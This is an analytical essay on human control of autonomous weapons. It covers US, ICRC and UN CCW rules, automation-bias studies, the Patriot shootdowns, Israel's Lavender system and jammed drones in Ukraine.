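Tracking does not require a weapon to understand reasons, because the "system" can include people, procedures and switches. A ship's gun may be unable to tell a missile from a fast friendly jet, but the gun and crew together respond to the difference if the crew switches the gun off whenever friendly jets are near. They would fail the condition if the crew left the gun on all day.

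Tracing is more likely to be a problem for the loitering munition. Suppose its engineers know how often the software misidentifies lorries but have never seen the road, while the commander knows the road but not the error rates. Between them they have the information needed to foresee a wrong strike, but no one person has all of it. Naming the commander as responsible would not solve this unless someone also explained the error rates to the commander.

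The pilot's drone meets the tracking condition until the target is locked, because the pilot can hold back if they see a soldier surrendering. After the lock, it meets the condition only if the pilot can still intervene or the software responds to the surrender. Tracing is straightforward if the pilot understands how the software behaves once it takes over.

This account explains why a person who presses a button may not control a weapon, and why a weapon can be under control without anyone approving each shot. It is less useful for deciding which weapons are under control, because tracking comes in degrees and the two conditions alone do not specify how many of the relevant facts a weapon must respond to. People's reasons also conflict. If a commander wants to terrorise a town, a weapon that bombs it efficiently responds to the commander's wishes but not to the moral reasons against bombing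 it. A ban on uncontrolled weapons would prevent few such crimes.

### Judgement in the American directive

A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term in DoDD 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. People exercise their judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and by determining that its use will comply with the laws of war. They do not have to steer it or approve each target.

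The phrase is vague, but the directive sets more specific requirements. The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, break off or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, the forces must test it again. Weapons subject to senior review need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from senior officials again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

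These rules mostly concern predictability. They also help with tracing, because they require training that explains a weapon's limits to the people who use it. But they set no minimum for an operator's knowledge of a target or time to make a decision. The directive also classifies the four weapons differently from the tests above. It does not cover mines, and it counts a drone as semi-autonomous if it attacks only a target its operator selected.

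The directive's 2023 wording may change in the update that the president ordered in June. The law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it. Congress has also required notice of waivers and an annual report on the autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. These requirements keep Congress informed but do not prevent a change. An update could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still weaken the tests and reviews that give it most of its meaning.

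### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC would replace some of that flexibility with fixed limits. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others if their targets, duration, area and scale of use were limited and a person could supervise them and intervene in time.

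The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives reasons for two of these rules, which the ICRC wanted to add to a draft then under discussion at the UN. The ICRC would prohibit weapons set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and any other weapon whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not carry a serious risk of breaking the law. It is illegal to attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, but he still has the shape and heat of a person. The ICRC also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons if armies developed them.

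The other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Some civilian objects become legitimate targets only through their use. An enemy may attack a civilian bus that an army has borrowed to move troops, but the bus might be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon finds it. A warship does not return to civilian use in this way. The rule is therefore useful for a weapon that strikes hours after launch, because the commander has less to predict.

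Fixed limits also rule out some attacks that a careful commander could make lawfully. For example, an army could not send an autonomous weapon against ordinary lorries, even if it knew that every lorry on a sealed-off road belonged to the enemy. The ICRC responds, based on experience, that once weapons exist, armed forces and others may modify or misuse them, however a careful commander would use them.

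### The text agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The elements are not law, and the group left open whether they would become law.

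The draft definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) covers a combination of weapons and other components that can together identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, compares this definition with earlier drafts. The group's December draft, preserved in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated". This excluded equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery.

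Sari doubts the chair's claim that the new phrase means the same thing. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The next attack may use different parts. EJIL: Talk! points out that people may therefore be unable to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Tracing also becomes harder, because a person can't readily understand a system whose parts change from one attack to the next.

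The definition also depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The chair said this explicitly in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He added that personnel can still determine a "specific group of targets" themselves, such as a formation they have identified. But if they give the weapon only a category of targets and let it determine which ones to attack, the weapon remains within the definition.

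The Russian drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows how difficult this could be to apply. If its operators chose the station and everything in it as their target group, the strike may not have been autonomous in the relevant sense, even if software picked out the propane tanks. If they sent the drone to look for anything resembling a tank, the strike probably was autonomous. Investigators can learn from the wreckage what the software was able to do, but they can't use it to establish what the operators had decided.

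The group agreed that compliance with the laws of war requires "control and human judgment". In this final wording, "human" qualifies only "judgment", so the phrase could be read as allowing some of the control to be automatic. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. At the group's March session, the American delegation had opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care". An Italian delegate said that people could exercise their judgement and control directly or indirectly.

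Turkey's delegate limited the phrase further, telling the chair that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On Turkey's reading, a weapon may also act autonomously, including to protect itself, within limits that a person has authorised. Turkey joined the consensus on the basis of that reading, so the agreed wording does not show that states agreed on what control requires.

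The group also removed material from the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. France said afterwards that the text lacked, among other things, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. An earlier draft had said that only a human could change them.

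The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows how one requirement became weaker. The chair said that ensuring people understand something is difficult, so he had changed the draft to ensure that it "can be understood". His later summary of the adopted text describes the same requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Tracing is stricter because it requires somebody to actually understand them.

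The three sets of rules treat the four weapons differently.

| | US directive | ICRC proposals | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Does not apply | Prohibited if people set it off | Unclear, since a pressure fuse hardly identifies a target |
| Ship's missile defence | Permitted with appropriate human judgement | Permitted against missiles, with supervision | Probably covered, and permitted with control and human judgement |
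| Loitering munition | Permitted after testing and review | Permitted against military radars within limits, prohibited against people | Permitted if its use can comply with the laws of war |
| Drone with a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon | Probably outside the definition |

The ICRC's rules are the easiest for outsiders to check, because an inspector could look at a target profile and see whether it describes a person. Checking compliance with the American rules depends on records and tests that the Pentagon holds. To apply the Geneva text, someone would have to decide case by case whether control and judgement were sufficient, and no independent body has that task.

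### "Develop", not "negotiate"

States then had to decide what to do with the text. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also describes two proposals for November's review conference. Seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on these weapons, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

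The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. The expert group received a mandate to continue developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group must advise states in 2028 on the instrument's legal status, particularly whether to make it binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said participants settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

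Support for a treaty was broad but smaller than the October vote might suggest. The October resolution, which 163 states supported, called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states in favour of a binding one in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belonged to the convention, they would have been a large majority of its members, but the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

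Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit the outcome. The group's mandate now covers the instrument itself rather than elements of one, but it does not commit anyone to be bound by the result.

### Reasons for and against a treaty

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to autonomous weapons, that nobody has given a convincing reason for extra prohibitions in advance, and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States says that the experts need more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons, and it favours voluntary exchanges about national practice. India warns against stigmatising new technology and points out that states face different threats.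 Turkey said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

Austria replies that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion will not resolve the remaining issues. South Africa finds it hard to justify continuing the same discussions after more than a decade. The UN human rights office expects armed groups and criminal organisations to gain access to weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons.

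The opponents are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. An attack that makes no distinction between soldiers and civilians is illegal whether a person or a program chooses the target. But the general rules give little guidance on how much a commander must know hours before a strike, or whether operators must be able to recall a weapon. States faced a similar gap with mines. Although indiscriminate attacks were already unlawful, states still adopted a protocol on mines under the convention because general principles left too much to the judgment of the people laying them.

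A stronger objection to a treaty is that the states with the most relevant weapons might not join. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of the proposed approach. South Korea wants all major states in the process, and South Africa supports negotiations but cautions against moving them outside the convention. Campaigners have suggested using the General Assembly instead, where no single state has a veto. A treaty from there could come sooner and be stricter, but it would not bind states that stayed out. It might still influence them by making buyers and allies reluctant to be associated with a prohibited weapon, and India's worry about stigma suggests this is possible.

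Until at least 2028, therefore, step 2 will depend mostly on general law and on standards that each government sets and can change for itself.

### Limits that developers set

A company can also refuse to let its product control weapons. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Such a limit can apply at the design stage, which the Geneva text no longer mentions.

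Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. In terms of the components above, the company thought predictability was missing. More reliable models could therefore remove its reason for refusing.

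The Pentagon held that it must be able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If those statements are taken at face value, the two sides disagreed little about what the Pentagon intended to do at the time. The dispute was about who could rule out these uses. The Pentagon did not accept that a supplier should restrict lawful military operations, and Anthropic did not want to rely on a policy that the Pentagon could change.

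The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by announcing that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. A supplier that insists on such a limit may risk more than the contract. The dispute did not immediately end the relationship, as the American military continued to use Claude during its war with Iran.

There is a reasonable case against letting companies restrict how armies use their models. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and an army cannot plan well if a supplier may forbid a use halfway through a war. But the company knows its model's failures better than most customers do, and refusing to sell a product for a purpose it cannot safely serve is ordinary commercial practice. The limit also covers only one company's models, and a weapon that hunts radars or vehicles does not need a large language model.

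OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon reportedly provides that the company's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control is required. The protection therefore depends on what the applicable rules require. DoDD 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, not human control of every attack. If the update requires less, the contract may protect less.

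## How well operators judge what a machine recommends

The American directive and the Geneva text both call for human judgement. An army can formally comply by giving someone at a screen the power to approve or reject each recommendation. Step 2 also requires that person to notice when the software is wrong and overrule it. The evidence on whether people do this comes from experiments with simple tasks and from wars in which operators approved strikes on the wrong target.

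### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. It leads to errors of commission, in which an operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on an ambulance that the software has labelled a troop carrier. It also leads to errors of omission, in which an operator fails to respond to something, such as an aircraft visible on the screen, because no alarm sounded.

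People can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Stanislav Petrov was right to doubt a computer's attack warning in 1983, but an officer who always doubted such warnings would sometimes dismiss a real attack.

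The aim is therefore for an operator's trust to match the machine's reliability, which is difficult when the machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that reported significantly more automation-bias errors when people used a consistently accurate machine than when they used one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 500 correct recommendations in a row comes to see checking as a waste of time. Better software can still reduce the total number of mistakes. For example, suppose its errors fall from 10 in 100 recommendations to 1 in 100, while the share that people catch falls from 70% to 10%. The errors that get through fall from 3 in 100 to 0.9 in 100. But the operator now contributes almost nothing, and the result depends on the software staying as good as it was in testing.

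Workload, training and responsibility all affect this balance. Operators who are short of time or can't see clearly have less evidence of their own to weigh against the machine's. Armies are also asking fewer people to do more checking. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting tool, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A heavy workload can also produce distrust, as when a crew gets a dozen false alarms an hour and starts switching the alarms off.

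Training can teach people where a machine fails or teach them to rely on it. Their trust also changes with experience. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods", when users think a new technology works better than it does and stop looking for errors. "Trust gaps" may follow, when the technology has improved but its users have not regained confidence in it. An army could therefore trust a system too much at first and trust the same system too little a few years later.

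How responsibility affects operators depends on which decisions they have to defend. Psychologists have found that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. If operators must justify every rejection in writing but never have to explain an approval, approving is safer for them. If they must sign for every strike and may face an inquiry when one goes wrong, they will probably reject more recommendations, including some good ones.

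### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from pictures whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

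In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested and trained. They also decided at random whether the advice would be correct.

Participants who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Skill at the task also mattered, with people who got every practice round wrong switching after more than 25% of recommendations, compared with 18% for people who got every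 one right. Harder rounds increased switching by about 3.5 percentage points.

Switching is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. The result for people who knew the most about AI is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly, and the statistical model explains very little of the variation in who switched. The study gives stronger evidence that a little familiarity with AI can make people more compliant than it does that experts are safe from automation bias.

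Members of the public do not approve air strikes, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets, who are training to be US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer the AI had given, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

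| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The second row is more relevant to step 2, because it covers only rounds where the AI was wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, but they still followed it about one time in twelve.

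The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and whether it was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them. The civilians barely reacted to either description. In a questionnaire, cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about the benefits of AI, but more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. More civilians agreed than disagreed.

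The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that it occurred in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that rejecting correct advice was much more common than accepting wrong advice. They counted anyone who did not switch to a correct recommendation as rejecting it, but the total number of trials suggests that this included people who had already given the right answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 trials with any AI advice, and the study counts 516. The true rate of rejecting correct advice is probably much lower than 44%.

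It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians, which is hardly better than guessing. They were also all at an American institution and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets' advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, which makes skill a less likely explanation. Background in AI had no detectable effect in that analysis, which counts against the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them.

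The test took about 12 minutes, and no lives depended on it. Participants were not tired, under pressure from a commander, or required to explain their mistakes. The researchers could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The experiment shows that automation bias varies between groups and that an army can achieve a lower rate than civilians, but it does not establish the rate among tired operators under pressure in a command post.

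### Aircraft that looked like missiles

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British defence ministry's accident summary, published in 2004, gives the following sequence of events.

1. The Patriot's radar detected the Tornado as it descended towards Kuwait.
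2. The computer compared its flight with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed it heading straight for the battery.
3. The system sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. Investigators thought the likeliest reason was a fault in the Tornado's equipment.
4. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed that they were under attack and fired.

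Ten days later, another Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friends from enemies. They say that an error in an automated decision aid set off a cascade of human and machine failures, and that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

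The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, since the missile would not have launched without them. They also had reason for doubt, because the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground throughout the invasion while allied aircraft flew thousands of missions, so almost any jet in the area was friendly. The lack of a reply to a radio query did not prove that the target was a missile, since a friendly jet with broken equipment would not have replied either. To that extent, the crew showed automation bias.

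But the crew had little other information. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The British investigators found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the computer would probably have changed its classification if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's course was about to change. But the crew thought a missile was seconds away from killing them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

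A more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado, but they might also have died if the next missile had been real. Narrower criteria, a working communications link and a rule about when to hold fire would have helped without requiring anyone to decide in under a minute whether the computer was wrong. People other than the crew had to make those decisions, mostly before the war began.

### Twenty seconds a name

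The people who reviewed targets in Gaza were not under attack from those targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications. The investigation, which the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. They described the following steps.

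1. In earlier wars, the army had attacked only senior militants in their homes, and officers spent a long time confirming each one's identity, rank and address. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, which meant tens of thousands of people.
2. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It looked for features that it had learned from known militants, such as patterns of communication. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a potential target.
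3. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names. They judged that 90% had been correctly linked to Hamas, and the army approved general use of the lists.
4. From then on, officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence for junior militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".
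5. Other software tracked the targets and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. Subject to an assessment of civilian harm, aircraft then bombed the house. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, but the number depended on the score commanders required, which they lowered on days when they ran short of targets. The officer who had called himself a stamp of approval said that superiors shouted at his team to produce more targets.

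The 90% figure may overstate how accurately Lavender identified fighters. It came from one sample, and accuracy probably fell when commanders lowered the required score, because this added people whom the software rated less likely to be militants. A link to Hamas also does not make someone a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training examples of militants included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry. He did not consider them militants, and said that including them made the software more likely to mark civilians.

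The officers knew that Lavender might mark police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or someone using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The 20-second check could not catch most of these mistakes, because officers listened for a male voice and many of those people were men. The check would catch the occasional woman, but if a militant had given his phone to his brother, the brother would still be approved as a target.

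The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was a terrorist. The IDF (2024) later published a fuller explanation of its targeting procedures, and updated the explanation in October 2026.

| | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
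|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores how likely people are to be militants | Organises and connects existing intelligence |
| What an entry means | In practice, an order to treat the person as a target | Never enough on its own to identify a target |
| What the analyst checks | Mainly that the target is a man | The underlying intelligence, independently |
| How the army assesses civilian harm | With a standard allowance for junior militants | Individually for each strike |

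Much of the IDF's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did. Both can be accurate, since analysts may spend only 20 seconds on a target even when the rules require them to examine each one independently. The accounts of what the software does are much harder to reconcile. The investigation quotes a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. If that tool was Lavender, it was more than a database. The centre's head also insisted that people made the decisions.

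The 20-second figure is also disputed. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records showing how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected.

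Even if the officers' account is entirely accurate, automation bias is not the best description of what happened, because the officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Several defended the arrangement, and one said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. Kahn and colleagues point out that when senior officers write procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers and not with the operator's psychology. Better training for analysts would not have changed a policy of accepting known errors. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

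Ronald Arkin hoped that removing emotion would mean fewer wrongful killings. One officer preferred the software for similar reasons, trusting a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But when he said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier", he was describing how removing emotion made a very large number of killings easier to approve.

### What a proper check costs

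A hypothetical example shows what an army gives up when it shortens the review. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the army strikes every target the reviewer approves. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation.

| | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review all 100 | 33 minutes | Almost 17 hours |
| Errors caught (assumed) | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 |
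| Wrong strikes | 9 | 3 |

The longer review prevents six more wrong strikes and takes about 16 more hours, or roughly 2 hours 40 minutes of work for each one prevented. If every wrong strike hits a home with a family in it, few people would call that too much work. An army that wants to attack all 100 targets in one morning can't do the longer review with one analyst, but ten analysts could finish it in an hour and forty minutes.

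Real reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If the careful reviewer rejected 1 in 10 of them, the army would avoid 7 wrong targets but lose 9 valid ones. A commander who counts only strikes will see that this reviewer approved 84 targets and the quick one 99, and may decide that the careful reviewer is the problem.

What the reviewer looks for can matter as much as the time spent. Suppose that 4 of the 10 errors involve a phone that has changed hands, and that a one-minute check of who is using it now would catch all four. Reviewing the whole list that way would take an hour and forty minutes and leave 6 wrong strikes. If the reviewer only confirms that the target is male, spending ten minutes is no better than spending 20 seconds.

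At Lavender's reported peak of 37,000 names, spending 20 seconds on each name would take about 206 hours in total, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours. Fifty analysts working twelve hours a day could finish the ten-minute reviews in a little over ten days. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish whether someone is a militant, and the list kept changing. Still, time seems to have been short largely because of how many people the army wanted to attack and how quickly, whereas the Patriot crew could not have gained time by adding staff.

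### A firefight without software

Ramos's account of the 2009 firefight in Afghanistan helps show what a person contributes when no software makes recommendations. He gave a mistaken order after his men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. He had air support, radios and an elite unit. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos's story is weak evidence for keeping a person in the loop, since his judgement failed. But a single mistake does not show that people are worse than machines either. We can't compare error rates without knowing how many similar decisions Ramos and other officers got right, and how a machine would have done in the same conditions. In a reply to Heller, the legal scholar Marta Bo objects to the claim that autonomous weapons will identify targets more accurately than any human, and thinks the comparison between the two is flawed.

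The mistake resembles automation bias, although the advice came mostly from people. Ramos trusted his snipers and machine-gunners, with good reason, and their agreement made him more confident. If three independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. But if the radio intercepts had led the snipers and gunners to expect an enemy in a particular place, their reports partly repeated the intercepts, and the chance of a shared mistake was much higher. The same can happen when an analyst confirms an AI's recommendation by looking at the data that produced it.

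By Ramos's own account, the reports agreed, which complicates his suggestion that software could have helped by combining them and pointing out contradictions. Software that only combined them might have labelled the location as hostile with high confidence, giving a tired officer another reason to shoot. To help, it would have needed information that the reports lacked, such as the position of every Ranger on the ridge.

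Ramos's case for human control is stronger on responsibility, which he accepted at once. A person who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to be careful, and an army that hears about a mistake immediately can prevent a repeat. If Ramos had approved a name on a list after 20 seconds, under a policy that accepted one error in ten, he might never have learned that he was wrong, and he could truthfully have said that he followed the procedure.

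## When jamming, speed or numbers remove the operator

Ramos, the Patriot crew and the analysts in Gaza could all have withheld approval. Armed forces also use weapons that attack without an operator's approval when jamming cuts the link to the operator, when a threat arrives too fast, or when one person would have to judge too many targets. People still make decisions before launch, and step 2 then depends on how much those decisions determine what the weapon does.

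### How a drone loses its pilot

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by video that the drone transmits by radio, and sends commands back the same way. A jammer broadcasts noise on those frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, which strongly favours a jammer near the target over a distant pilot. If both transmit with equal power, and the drone is 500 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the noise reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the commands. Other jammers interfere with satellite navigation, and a drone that loses both signals cannot receive commands or determine its position.

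Onboard image recognition can take over from the pilot at the end of the flight. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watches a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flies by hand and selects a target, an old car on a dirt road. When the monitor flashes red, the drone has locked on, and the pilot lets go of the stick. A small onboard computer then tracks the car through the camera and steers towards it. The software controls only the last 500 metres, or 20 seconds of flight at 25 metres a second.

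The Lupynis is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the car. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes a drone with slightly more automation. Its software detects possible targets and draws a rectangle around each, and the drone homes in once the pilot confirms the attack. The manufacturer says the rectangles show pilots targets they might otherwise miss. The pilot still decides whether to attack, though automation bias can affect that decision.

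Holding a target and choosing one are different tasks for the software. To hold a target, it has to find where one object has moved since the last camera frame. It typically fails by switching to something similar nearby, so the drone usually still hits something close to what the pilot intended. To choose a target, the software has to classify each thing the camera passes over, for example as a "fuel tank" or not. It can then misidentify an object anywhere along the route, and nobody will have looked at that object beforehand.

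Russia's Molniya is a cheap plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres. Kohanets' *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* describes a version that locks on to targets automatically. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a newer version with no control antenna. A camera and a computer handle the navigation, the search and the final attack. Jammers therefore have no control link to cut and radio detectors have no signal to pick up, but the Russian operators also can't call the drone back.

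An army can sometimes keep the pilot despite jamming. Some FPV drones around Kharkiv send video and receive commands through a trailing glass fibre, which jammers cannot affect. Euromaidan Press cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, as saying that Russia is testing a fibre-guided Molniya drone. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, so it won't suit every mission. Where it does work, an army that removes the pilot is choosing to do so for cost and convenience.

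Before launching a drone without a link, people still choose its route, the categories of target it looks for, and what it does when something goes wrong. The last choice can affect who is killed. In December 2026 Vlasti.net, a Ukrainian site, summarised a Financial Times report on Russian drones over Kyiv that use AI to find targets. Beskrestnov explained that when jamming disrupts such a drone, its standard program keeps searching for a target until the fuel runs out, while another program has it strike wherever it is. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports his warning about indiscriminate strikes. Ukrainian jamming may push a drone off course, but Russian programmers chose how it responds. They could have made it disarm its warhead, or head for open ground if it could still navigate.

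### The strike of 6 July

The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case of a drone apparently choosing its own target and killing people. A small Russian drone dived towards the station but hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds, according to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net.

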